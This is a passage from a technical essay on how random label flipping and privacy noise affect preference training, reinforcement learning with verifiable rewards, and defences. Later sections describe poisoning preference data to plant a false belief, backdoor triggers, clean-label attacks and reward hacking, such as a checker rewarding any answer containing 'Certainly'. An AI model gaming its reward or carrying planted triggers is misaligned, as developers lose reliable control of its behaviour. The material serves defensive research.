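| 0.4 | 0.41 | 25,000 |

These figures are exact for evenly split comparisons but too low for lopsided ones. When 95% of raters agree, clean labels vary very little, so flips increase the variance by a larger proportion. At *f* = 0.1, matching 1,000 clean labels on such a comparison takes about 4,000 noisy labels.

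The added flips also land on data that already contains errors. If 25% of the labels are wrong and a developer flips 10% at random, the error rate rises to 30% rather than 35%, because some flips correct wrong labels. (The factors 1 − 2*f* multiply to give 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which corresponds to *f* = 0.3.) The developer still needs many more labels. With 25% random errors, it takes 4,000 labels to match 1,000 perfect ones, and the added noise raises this to 6,250. If the original labels had been perfect, the same noise would have added only 563.

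An error rate of 25% is plausible. Wang, Zheng and colleagues cite agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and the crowd workers who labelled its data, and 72.6% between the labellers OpenAI used for training data. On about a quarter of the pairs in Anthropic's dataset, their ten reward models on average scored the response the rater had rejected higher, even though the models had trained on those labels. In one of these pairs, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test, and the rater chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice. When they had GPT-4 relabel a separate validation set, its labels matched 95.6% of the original labels that best fit the reward models' scores, and 16.4% of those that fit worst.

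Some disagreement, however, reflects real differences in preference. When 73 raters in 100 prefer A, the other 27 may simply like B, and the reward model learns from that split that the reward gap is about 1. Only mistakes count as flips already in the data. The data rarely shows which labels are mistakes, so the 25% is a rough figure. Natural mistakes also probably cluster on close comparisons, while added noise would not.

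### Experiments with flipped preferences

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the effect using data for which they knew every correct label. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. A much smaller model, T5-Large, wrote eight responses to each prompt. They grouped these into four pairs and labelled each pair using the large model's scores. They then corrupted a chosen share of the labels, trained the small model on them with DPO, and counted how often the large model scored its new responses above its old ones. They ran this on summaries of Reddit posts and on helpful dialogue. Their penalty weight of 0.5 corresponds to β = 2, as in the example above.

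When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, each 10-percentage-point increase in noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% noise, the trained model still beat the model from before training more than half the time. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, training made the model slightly worse.

The ideal formula predicts a gentler decline. In the two-response example, raising the flip rate from 30% to 40% lowers the favoured response's share from 68% to 59%, and raising it to 50% lowers the share by another 9 points. The comparison is loose because a share is not a win rate, but limited data would explain a steeper fall. At *f* = 0.4, a dataset is only as informative as an unflipped one that is one twenty-fifth its size, and at 0.45, one hundredth.

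Gao and colleagues also tried making mistakes more likely on pairs close in quality, and adding random numbers to the scores before comparing them. At equal error rates, these did about as much harm as uniform flips. Keeping only pairs with a clear difference in quality helped with these two types of noise, whose errors are concentrated among close pairs, but not with uniform flips, which affect clear and close pairs equally often. Strengthening the penalty for moving away from the base policy didn't help either, and sometimes made things worse. That makes sense if noise already weakens optimisation, because a stronger penalty weakens it further.

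These experiments used small, older models and replaced human judges with a model. The results still match the theory on the main point, that moderate flipping degrades the policy gradually and doesn't reverse what it learns.

### Training methods that tolerate flips

Ordinary preference training is sensitive to flips because it gives the most weight to labels that contradict the model. If the model has correctly learned a reward gap of 3 between two responses, a flipped label gets about 20 times the weight of a true one. Liang and colleagues identify this weighting in DPO and reduce it in their method, which also drops the pairs with the highest loss as training goes on. In tests with Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, flipping 40% of the labels lowered the win rate of models trained with their method by at most 4%.

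Unlike Gao and colleagues' filter, which used only how clear the comparison was, Liang and colleagues' filter can catch uniform flips because it compares each label with the model's prediction. It can do so only once the model has learned something. Liang and colleagues calculate that if 30% of labels are flipped and raters split 60 to 40, true and flipped labels reliably differ in loss only once ordinary DPO is within 4 percentage points of its final predictions.

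Nishimori and colleagues change the loss so that flips cancel out. They use losses for which ℓ(*z*) + ℓ(−*z*) equals a constant *K*, where *z* is the gap in favour of the recorded winner. Under random flips the expected loss becomes

$$(1-f)\,\ell(z) + f\,\ell(-z) = (1-2f)\,\ell(z) + fK$$

This is the clean loss multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The best-fitting model is therefore the same as on clean data, and the developer doesn't need to know *f*. The ordinary logistic loss lacks this property. Their main guarantee covers only the order of the responses, so a developer who also needs accurate gaps may need another method. Because of the factor 1 − 2*f*, training with flips still requires more labels.

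Wu and colleagues' method, Dr. DPO, gives less weight to pairs whose label is improbable under the model, and a setting β′ controls how much less. At β′ = 1, minimising their loss over a whole dataset amounts to maximising the average probability that the model gives to the recorded winners. Minimising the sigmoid loss, one of Nishimori and colleagues' symmetric losses, has the same solution. The two groups started from different theories but reached nearly the same remedy, which is to keep improbable labels from affecting training more than probable ones.

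Such methods are most useful against unintended noise, because a developer who added the noise knows *f* and can correct for it directly. Methods that discount surprising labels also discount honest votes from people with unusual tastes, because the model assigns those votes as low a probability as flipped ones.

### Random flips in reinforcement learning

Most of the recent experiments on random errors use a related kind of training, in which a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Researchers can flip these rewards just as they flip preference labels. Because the correct answers are known, they can also measure exactly how much worse the policy performs.

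Some results suggest that models can learn well even when many rewards are flipped. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed 40% of the rewards while training Qwen-2.5-7B on maths. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, the rewards were reversed question by question, so on a reversed question wrong answers earned the reward and right answers earned nothing. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards.

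Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, explain why so much noise can do so little harm. They describe a checker by a single number, *J*, which is the share of correct answers it rewards (the true-positive rate) minus the share of wrong answers it rewards (the false-positive rate). A correct answer earns *J* more than a wrong one on average, so *J* measures how much signal is left. If a developer flips every reward with probability *f*, then

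$$J = (1-f) - f = 1-2f$$

which is the factor that shrinks small gaps in preference data. Flipping 40% of rewards leaves *J* = 0.2.

Rad and colleagues analyse group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method that draws several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Let *b* be the probability that the policy answers wrongly, η the learning rate and *s*(*b*) the standard deviation of the reward. Then *b* changes over time as

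$$\dot b = -\eta\,\frac{J}{s(b)}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

Everything on the right-hand side except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* determines which way the policy moves. Wrong answers die out when *J* is above zero and take over when it is below zero. At zero, the policy drifts. As long as *J* stays above zero, noise in this idealised model changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

The delay can be long. With a perfect checker, the remaining errors eventually fall as 1/*t*², where *t* is training time, so halving them requires increasing the total training time to about 1.4 times its current length. If the checker sometimes rejects correct answers, the errors fall only as 1/*t*, so halving them requires doubling the total training time.

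Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen-2.5-3B for two passes over the data to write Python programs. Accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative. But because the training budget was fixed, the delay lowered accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that at *J* = 0.3 the model scored 16.0 when most errors came from rejecting correct programs and 14.6 when most came from accepting wrong ones, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

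The penalty for leaving the base policy explains the apparent conflict between this result and the earlier one, in which noise acts as weaker optimisation and so changes the final policy. Without a penalty, even a weak signal eventually pushes the policy all the way to correct answers. When there is a penalty, training stops where it balances the reward, and a smaller *J* moves that point closer to the base policy. Training on human preferences normally includes the penalty, so more training alone would not undo the effect of the flips.

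#### Where the tolerance breaks down

*J* leaves much unexplained. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of its rewards, even though the theory predicts only slower learning at *J* = 0.4. In experiments by El Mansouri that Gupta and Joshi review, random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Part of that damage may come from the training set-up, which lacked the usual limit on how far a single update can move the policy. Restoring the limit in a short test recovered about 6 points.

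The effect also depends on whether the developer flips whole groups of rewards or individual ones. Plesner found that reversing every reward in up to 15% of answer groups kept the best score within 2 points of clean training, but reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A likely reason is that GRPO learns only from differences within a group. If all eight answers to a question are correct, their rewards are equal, so GRPO learns nothing from them, and reversing all eight doesn't change that. Reversing only one creates a false difference, and because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, it pushes the model strongly away from a correct answer. Flipping preference labels resembles reversing individual rewards, since a developer normally flips each label separately.

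Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reject the claim of robustness to noise altogether. They re-examined a dataset of supposedly wrong answer keys from earlier work and excluded 16.4% of it, mostly because the "wrong" answers were correct. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems, all with wrong keys, it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with clean training, no better than when it was rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. Given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than it had before training. Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of real mistakes. They found errors in 372 of 600 database questions written by human annotators, and training on the uncorrected versions lowered accuracy by 5 to 12%.

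They object that Lv and colleagues' random reversals don't resemble the errors of a real checker, which applies the same rule every time. Given a wrong answer key, a checker rejects the correct answer and rewards one particular wrong answer on every attempt. In this dataset the wrong keys were the model's own earlier mistakes, so training rewarded it for repeating them.

Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two results by arguing that training tolerates random flips but not wrong labels that follow the model's own errors. That is fair, but the results are also closer than the titles suggest. Lv and colleagues' model lost 3.8 points on MATH-500 with 40% of rewards reversed, and Zhu and Kang's lost a little over 3 with half the keys wrong. The losses at those rates are about the same, though one group calls its result strong robustness and the other calls its result destruction. Lv and colleagues'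 experiment is the closer match for noise that a developer adds on purpose, because the developer can make sure that the flips don't depend on the content of the answers.

The 40% figure also calls for caution because much of the improvement evidently needed very little information about correctness, so losing most of that information did little harm. In another run in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, the model was rewarded only for using phrases typical of careful reasoning, whether or not its answer was right, and it too passed 70%. *Spurious Rewards*, a paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that Qwen2.5-Math models improved greatly even with random rewards, while Llama and OLMo models did not. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards, compared with 29.1 with correct ones.

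Researchers disagree about the cause. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to a bias in GRPO that amplifies whatever the model already prefers, in this case writing out its reasoning as Python-like code. Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B only 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that gains from noisy or random rewards on Qwen2.5 do not carry over to Llama or OLMo. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. The survey also largely leaves out reward models trained on human preferences, so the evidence that language models tolerate heavy random noise comes mainly from one family of models and from tasks with a correct answer.

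### Rare preferences and checks on raters

Needing 1/(1 − 2*f*)² times as many labels matters little for a preference that appears in a million comparisons, but much more for one that appears in fifty. Suppose speakers of a less common language contribute 50 comparisons about a point of politeness, and 70% of such speakers prefer the formal version. With clean labels, the chance that most of the 50 labels favor the less formal version is about 0.2%, counting half of any ties. At *f* = 0.25, it is about 8%. With 5,000 comparisons, the same noise would make no practical difference. If a reward model can't detect the smaller group's preference, it will probably apply what it has learned from everyone else.

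Noise also doesn't help a minority that disagrees with the majority on the same comparison. If 10% of raters prefer B, flipping labels at *f* = 0.1 raises B's apparent support to 18%, but the extra votes are random and the majority still wins. The dissenters' votes also become harder to tell from noise. A developer who then filters out surprising labels will remove honest minority votes along with the flipped ones.

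Checks on raters suffer in a similar way. Developers often give two people the same comparison and measure how often they agree. Flipping both labels independently turns a true agreement rate *A* into

$$A' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2f)^2\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The shrinkage factor is squared because noise can flip either label. OpenAI's 72.6% agreement rate would fall to 64.5% at *f* = 0.1 and 58.1% at *f* = 0.2. Two raters who always agreed would appear to agree only 68% of the time at *f* = 0.2. A developer who knows *f* can recover the true average across many raters.

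Random flipping increases the number of test comparisons needed to judge one rater. Suppose a developer uses comparisons with undisputed answers to tell raters who are right 90% of the time from raters who are right 70% of the time, and accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction. This takes about 40 test comparisons per rater with clean labels and about 160 at *f* = 0.2. The developer can avoid the extra comparisons by checking raters before flipping the labels. This isn't possible when the flips happen on the rater's side to protect privacy, so a careless or dishonest rater can go undetected for about four times as long.

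## Does noise protect against people who submit false feedback?

Randomly flipping feedback labels makes a dishonest rater harder to catch, so it works as a defence only if it reduces the rater's influence enough to outweigh this. The size of that reduction depends on where the developer adds the noise.

### Noise in the training procedure

Noise protects best against false feedback when the developer leaves the raters' labels unchanged and randomises the training instead. The developer might add a random term to the loss before minimising it, or add random numbers to the finished model's parameters. With enough noise, the procedure satisfies differential privacy, meaning that changing any one item in the dataset changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) point out in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* that this property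 also limits an attacker, because a false label is one changed item.

Falsifying *k* labels amounts to changing one item *k* times in a row, and each change multiplies the probability by at most e^ε. So

$$P(\text{outcome after } k \text{ false labels}) \;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon}\, P(\text{outcome on clean data})$$

At ε = 0.1, ten false labels can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most 2.7. For a hundred false labels the limit is about 22,000, which is too high to be useful. Suppose that training on clean data has a 1% chance of producing a model that claims wags (the fictional animal from *LLM Hypnosis*) exist. Ten false labels could raise that chance to at most 2.7%. The limit is 20% with thirty false labels and about 99% with 46.

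Ma and colleagues state the same result using a number that measures how far the trained model is from the one the attacker wants. To reduce the expected value of this number to 1/τ of its original value, the attacker must change at least log(τ)/ε items. At ε = 0.1, he must change at least 7 items to halve it and 47 to reduce it to a hundredth. The guarantee holds even if he knows the whole dataset, the training method and the amount of noise, as long as he doesn't know the random numbers drawn.

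The figure of 47 items doesn't depend on the size of the dataset either. A developer with a million labels can usually use a smaller ε than one with a thousand, and so protect against more false labels. But a larger dataset doesn't help if the number of false labels grows with it. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of privacy to preference training, and in its bound the error due to privacy is proportional to 1/√(ε*n*), where *n* is the number of labels. If 1% of the labels are false, holding *k*ε at 1 requires ε = 100/*n*. Then ε*n* is always 100, and collecting more labels no longer reduces this error. The bound has a separate term for falsified labels, which no choice of ε makes smaller.

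So far their method is a theoretical benchmark. It draws the final policy at random from the candidates, favoring those that fit the labels well, and they acknowledge that this isn't computationally efficient. Earlier private methods for preference training met a weaker standard, which allows the e^ε limit to be exceeded by a small amount δ. Ma and colleagues show that this standard also protects less. A finite number of changes to the data might reduce an attacker's expected loss to zero, which is impossible under the strict standard.

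Real attackers may achieve less than the bound allows. Ma and colleagues attacked simple statistical models trained with differential privacy. On an artificial dataset of 317 points at ε = 0.1, altering ten points barely helped the attacker, although the bound allowed a reduction of up to 63% in the quantity he was trying to minimize. The attacks worked better with more altered points or a higher ε. On a dataset of 1,598 red wines at ε = 1, altering 100 wines noticeably pushed the model toward giving one of the worst wines a high rating. These attackers could rewrite the data points, which a rater who only votes can't do.

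The protection also depends heavily on what the developer counts as one item. If each vote is an item, ε = 0.1 puts no useful limit on the combined effect of the few hundred votes in *LLM Hypnosis*. User-level privacy treats everything from one account as a single item, so at the same ε, all of that attacker's votes together could change the probability of an outcome by at most a factor of 1.11. This takes more noise, because the noise has to hide a whole account's votes rather than one. The attacker can still open more accounts, so the developer also has to check that accounts belong to different people, which is a more familiar problem.

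Noise protects against false feedback by limiting how much any small group of labels, true or false, can affect the model. If ten people report in good faith that a model's advice about a rare drug is dangerous, their labels can also make a corrected model at most 2.7 times as likely.

### Voting across noisy copies

A developer can also get a guarantee from flipped labels, but only by using many sets of flips. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, consider training a classifier over and over, each time on a fresh copy of the labels in which every label flips with probability *f*. The classifiers then vote on a new input. If a share *p* of them agree on the answer, the majority would have given the same answer with up to *r* of the original labels falsified, where

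$$r \le \frac{-\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2f)\,\log\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

This works because the flips blur the difference between the honest dataset and a falsified version of it. If the two differ in only a few labels, many of their noisy copies look alike, so the classifiers trained on them vote in similar proportions. A large majority on one dataset therefore can't become a minority on the other. The formula gives these limits on how many labels an attacker can falsify without changing the answer:

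| Flip rate | 90% of classifiers agree | 99% agree | 99.9% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 19 | 34 |
| 0.45 | 25 | 80 | 137 |

More noise gives a larger guarantee for the same level of agreement, but it makes the classifiers disagree more. At *f* = 0.45, 99% of them agree only if a great many labels support the same prediction.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid training all these classifiers. They use linear classifiers on fixed features, for which they can calculate a safe bound on the vote directly. On a test of telling dogs from fish in photographs, they guaranteed 81.3% accuracy against an attacker who could have pushed an undefended classifier below 1%. The defence lowers accuracy even when nobody attacks. On handwritten 1s and 7s, the defended classifier was 94.5% accurate, compared with 99.1% for the undefended one.

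In principle, a developer could certify a reward model's rankings this way by training only its last layer and leaving the rest of the language model fixed. Each certificate would cover only the ranking of one pair of responses, so the policy could still learn to produce responses that no certificate covers.

The guarantee also depends on the vote, not on the noise alone. Flipping the labels once and training one model on the result gives only one vote, so there is no majority to measure. The developer also needs the original labels to make fresh noisy copies, so this defence is unavailable when labels are flipped before the developer receives them.

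### Noise on each label

Flipping each label once with probability *f*, before training, does satisfy differential privacy for the labels, because all later steps use only the resulting labels. The e^(*k*ε) limit therefore still applies, but ε is much larger. At *f* = 0.25, ε is 1.1, so ten false labels could multiply the probability of an outcome by up to 59,000. Reducing ε to 0.1 would require a flip rate of 0.475 and about 400 times as many labels.

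When more raters lie, the effect depends on whether they do so before or after the developer adds noise. Suppose 600 of 1,000 raters prefer response A. Each rater votes once, and the developer flips labels at a rate of *f* = 0.25, then corrects for the flips. Fifty of the raters who prefer A decide to report B.

If they lie before the noise, A has 550 votes instead of 600. The correction undoes the flips on average, as in the earlier example at *f* = 0.2, so the estimate for A is 55%, the same as without noise.

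The liars can have more effect if they bypass the noise. In the strictest privacy arrangement, the flips happen on the rater's own device, so someone who controls the device can send B directly and claim it is the randomised result. If these 50 people had been honest, an average of 37.5 of their labels would have been for A after the noise. If they all send B directly, none are, which lowers A's share of the labels by 3.75 points. At *f* = 0.25, the correction doubles this to 7.5 points.

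An intruder who edits the stored file does the most damage, because he can pick 50 labels that all favour A after the flips.

| What happens | Average labels for A in the file | A's share after correction | False labels needed to erase A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody lies | 550 | 60% | – |
| 50 raters lie before the noise | 525 | 55% | 100 |
| 50 raters bypass the noise | 512.5 | 52.5% | 67 |
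| An intruder changes 50 stored labels | 500 | 50% | 50 |

Leaving out the correction doesn't help. The honest liars' shift would appear smaller, at 2.5 points, but A's lead over 50% would shrink by the same factor, so it would still take 100 honest liars to erase that lead.

Stronger privacy makes the bypass more powerful. Each rater who uses it moves the corrected result (1 − *f*)/(1 − 2*f*) times as far as an ordinary liar would, which is 1.5 times at *f* = 0.25, 3 times at *f* = 0.4, and 10.5 times at *f* = 0.475. At the last rate, the same 50 people would lower the estimate for A from 60% to 7.5%. Zhou and colleagues note that Cheu, Smith and Ullman found a similar effect in their work on manipulation of local differential privacy, for the simpler problem of estimating an average. A developer can prevent the bypass by flipping the labels on their own server, but raters must then trust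 the developer with their real votes.

The noise also makes false feedback harder to detect. At *f* = 0.25, the flips alone give the corrected share a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so a developer who expected 60% and got 55% could easily attribute the difference to chance.

### The bounds for the two orders

Weng and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for a policy trained on the labels. They measure how much true reward the trained policy loses compared with a good reference policy. Each label is corrupted with probability α, in the Huber sense, and *c*(ε) = 1/(1 − 2*f*) is the factor by which the correction magnifies errors. Up to a constant, the loss is at most

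$$\text{false labels, then noise:}\quad \kappa\left(c(\varepsilon)\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\zeta)}{n}} + \alpha\right)$$

$$\text{noise, then false labels:}\quad \kappa\left(c(\varepsilon)\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\zeta)}{n}} + c(\varepsilon)\,\alpha\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of labels, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and ζ is the small probability that the bound fails. The factor κ is larger when the data provides little information about the kinds of responses the reference policy gives.

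The square-root term is the sampling error. Noise multiplies it by *c*(ε), but it goes to zero as the developer collects more labels. The second term comes from the false labels and doesn't shrink with more data. It stays at α, its value without noise, if the labels are falsified before the noise is added, and rises to *c*(ε)α if they are falsified afterward. Weng and colleagues show that these rates are the best possible apart from κ, so a better training method couldn't use the noise to remove the effect of the false labels.

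The result also covers training in rounds, where the policy keeps producing new responses for raters to label. The bounds hold even if the corruption depends on everything that happened in earlier rounds, so a liar can't exceed them by watching the model change and adapting. Zhou and colleagues prove weaker bounds for linear models against the stronger adversary who inspects the labels before choosing which to change. Here too, noise makes false labels more damaging only when the labels are falsified after the noise is added.

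The loss function limits the damage in Weng and colleagues' method. Under the ordinary logistic loss, the penalty for contradicting a label has no upper limit. Their method, taken from *Square χPO*, instead penalises the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, which cannot exceed 1 in the version without noise. A developer can use that loss without adding any noise, and the bound is then at its lowest. Weng and colleagues leave open whether the ordinary loss has a comparable guarantee.

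Zhou and colleagues tested whether the order matters for an actual language model. They had GPT-4o write 1,697 pairs of responses about financial decisions and labelled the less risky response in each pair as preferred. They then falsified labels at random with α = 0.1 and trained GPT2-large on the result, using a form of DPO that corrects for known flips. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, compared GPT2-large's answers from before and after preference training.

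At ε = 1, the trained model won 69.6% of comparisons when the false labels came before the noise and 65.4% when they came after. This difference could be due to chance, because the spread across five runs was about 5 points either way. At ε = 0.5, the win rates were 64.4% and 58.6%, with a spread of under 3 points. The win rate at ε = 0.5 without any false labels was 65.8%, so false labels lowered it by 1.4 points when they came before the noise and 7.2 points when they came after.

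The results differ because noise added after the lies turns some of them back into true labels. At ε = 0.5, about 40% of the labels end up wrong when the lies come first, and 44% when the noise comes first. With so many labels already wrong, that increase removes over a third of the remaining signal. The experiment is small, and its liars falsified labels at random rather than where it would do the most harm.

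### What attacks on preference data exploit

Rosenfeld and colleagues distinguish attackers who change only labels from those who can also change the inputs. Some attackers in the second group plant a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a particular pattern appears. All of these attacks have counterparts in preference data, and noise affects each differently.

An organised group might vote against one kind of answer wherever it appears, for example any criticism of a company. Honest raters judge the same comparisons, so the group's influence depends on its share of the votes. Randomly flipping labels does not reduce that influence and may increase it. A privacy guarantee for the whole training procedure could stop a group of ten, but a group large enough to outvote honest raters will usually be far too large for the guarantee to place any meaningful limit on its influence.

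The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* had no honest raters to outvote, because nobody else was asking about wags. If a similar attacker cast only three votes on a choice between a true and a false claim, flips at *f* = 0.25 would turn the majority against him about 16% of the time. With twenty votes, this would happen about 0.4% of the time. Like honest raters, he needs four times as many votes for the same precision than he would without noise, but he can easily supply them on a subject that no one else cares about.

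Uncorrected flips would also limit how strongly the model learned his claim, because the reward gap cannot exceed 1.1 at *f* = 0.25. But if the base policy were equally likely to make either claim, training at an optimisation strength of β = 2 (a penalty weight of 0.5) would multiply the odds of the false claim by e^(2 × 1.1), or about 9, so the model would still make it 90% of the time.

A backdoor works in much the same way. An attacker who contributes both prompts and votes could include an odd phrase in his prompts and always prefer the harmful response. Honest users would almost never type the phrase, so their votes would do little to counteract his, and the model would look normal in ordinary tests. If noise flipped a quarter of his labels, the other three quarters would still favor the harmful response. User-level privacy would be more useful, provided he had only a few accounts, because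 it limits the combined effect of everything submitted from each one.

Noise also doesn't help identify an attacker whose labels are true. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker alters training examples but their labels still appear correct. An attacker could do something similar with preference data by always pairing a well-written answer that contains a false claim with a clumsy but accurate one. Raters who honestly preferred the better writing would teach the model the false claim. Checking their votes would reveal nothing wrong, and flipping some of them would weaken the effect of the false claim only as much as it weakened everything else the model learned from the data.

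Raters who exaggerate to get a policy that suits them, like the one in Kleine Buening and colleagues' example, pose a different problem because they want to influence the model, not break it. Random flips would shrink the average effect of such a rater's votes, but everyone else's would shrink by the same factor. If the developer then corrected for the flips, the exaggeration that worked best for the rater without noise would, on average, still work best.

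## Does noise stop a model from exploiting errors in its reward?

A policy can exploit an error in its reward even when every rater is honest, as happened with the model that learned to praise itself. To prevent this, noise would have to lower the reward for exploiting the error by more than it lowers the reward for doing the task well. Noise that doesn't depend on the content of the responses generally affects both rewards similarly.

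To see why, write a response's score as a sum:

$$S = Q + X + N$$

Here $Q$ is the response's quality, $X$ is exploitable error, such as a bonus for length, and $N$ is noise. Suppose that across the base policy's responses all three are independent and normally distributed with an average of zero. Among responses with score $s$, the average quality and the average error are

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S=s] = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_X^2+\sigma_N^2}\,s, \qquad \mathbb{E}[X \mid S=s] = \frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_X^2+\sigma_N^2}\,s$$

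Selecting for high scores therefore raises quality and error in the ratio $\sigma_Q^2 : \sigma_X^2$. The variance of the noise cancels out.

Suppose quality has a variance of 1 and exploitable error has a variance of 0.5. Without noise, a response that scores two standard deviations above average gains 1.63 in quality and 0.82 in error. Noise with a variance of 1.5 reduces these gains to 1.15 and 0.58, and the rest of the response's high score comes from the noise. In best-of-N selection, a developer needs about 27 responses to get a winner two standard deviations above average. With the noise, the developer needs about 260 responses to bring the quality gain back to 1.63, which also brings the error back to 0.82.

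If the developer adds fresh noise to every score during reinforcement learning, even this reduction mostly disappears, because the noise averages out over training. Flipping labels shrinks small reward gaps by the same factor whether they come from differences in quality or from errors in the reward.

The argument also holds when quality and error are correlated. If their covariance is *c*, the ratio of the gain in quality to the gain in error becomes $(\sigma_Q^2+c) : (\sigma_X^2+c)$, which still doesn't depend on the noise. A negative *c* means that responses that exploit the error tend to be worse. With variances of 1 for quality and 4 for error, and *c* = −1.5, selecting responses with rewards two standard deviations above the mean lowers average quality by 0.71. Adding noise with a variance of 2 reduces this loss to 0.50 but doesn't eliminate it.

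Weaker selection can help a developer who has optimised too hard. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give an example in which scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while true quality rises until the score reaches 0.92 and then falls to zero. On a scale where the best possible response has a quality of 1, their formula gives an average quality of 0.19 for a single draw, 0.68 for best-of-12 and 0.27 for best-of-100. Someone who draws 100 responses would benefit from a little noise in the scores, because the winner would come from the very top less often. But drawing only 12 gives much the same benefit with about an eighth of the sampling. Their method, HedgeTune, finds the best number of draws by using a one-time sample of responses scored by both the reward model and a more trustworthy judge.

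### How flipped labels create new errors

The derivation assumes that the noise stays independent of the responses. A reward model that has memorised flipped labels breaks this assumption because it mis-scores the same responses in the same direction every time. The policy can exploit these errors like any others.

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) shows that a single unlucky comparison can lead a model to favor a poor response. In one example, the dataset has many comparisons involving a good response but very few involving a poor one. If the true reward gap is 1, the poor response wins a single comparison 27% of the time, and preference training can then give it a large share of the final policy. For DPO and several related methods, Rashidinejad and Tian also construct problems with three possible responses and rewards between 0 and 1 in which the trained policy falls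 at least 0.15 short of the best one with a probability of about 10% or more, however large the dataset is. Keeping the trained policy close to the base policy doesn't prevent this. Flipping labels at *f* = 0.25 would raise the poor response's chance of winning that comparison in the first example from 27% to 38%.

A good response can also lose by chance if it appears in few comparisons. Training then makes it rarer, even if the base policy favoured it.

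Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of noisy labels in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They treated the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, used them to label pairs of responses, and trained much smaller reward models on the labels. In one version, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters. They then used the small reward models to select responses or train a language model, and checked whether the true score fell while the small models' scores kept rising. In best-of-N selection, averaging the scores of five small reward models prevented this fall when the labels were clean, but not when they were noisy.

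Khalaf and colleagues used a similar set-up, with 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Reward hacking sometimes appeared with clean labels but was more pronounced with 25% random label noise. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), 15% label noise lowered the true reward for every training method tested.

None of these experiments tested noise as a defence. They compared clean and noisy labels without adding labels to compensate for the noise. A developer could probably average away the additional errors by collecting enough extra labels, but the exploitation that occurs with clean labels would remain.

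Coste and colleagues tested two remedies that deal with chance errors more directly. They gave each response the lowest score from any of the five reward models, or subtracted a penalty for disagreement among the models. Each remedy prevented overoptimisation in best-of-N selection, even with noisy labels. In reinforcement learning with PPO, they also needed a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for moving away from the base policy. Without either remedy, that penalty needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final policy's performance.

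Rashidinejad and Tian instead change the labels during training. If a comparison is untrustworthy, its dynamic label moves toward a value at which the comparison stops shifting the policy in either direction. Like label smoothing, this softens labels, but the amount depends on the comparison. Random flipping, by contrast, weakens well-supported and poorly supported preferences alike. They combined dynamic labels with an objective that guards against responses that the training data covers poorly. The combination beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and up to 11.5 on Arena-Hard, two tests of chat models.

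Neither remedy is likely to catch an error that most raters share. If thousands of them mistake length for thoroughness, plenty of data will support the mistake, and all five reward models will overrate long answers in the same way.

### Random and systematic errors in the same task

Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always find the right answer. Before training, both models answered about 20% of questions correctly. Training used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with four answers to each of 64 questions at every step. The researchers made the checker err in different ways and measured each trained model's accuracy on 500 new questions.

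| Checker | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rewards half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rewards any answer within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Rewards any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Rewards any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

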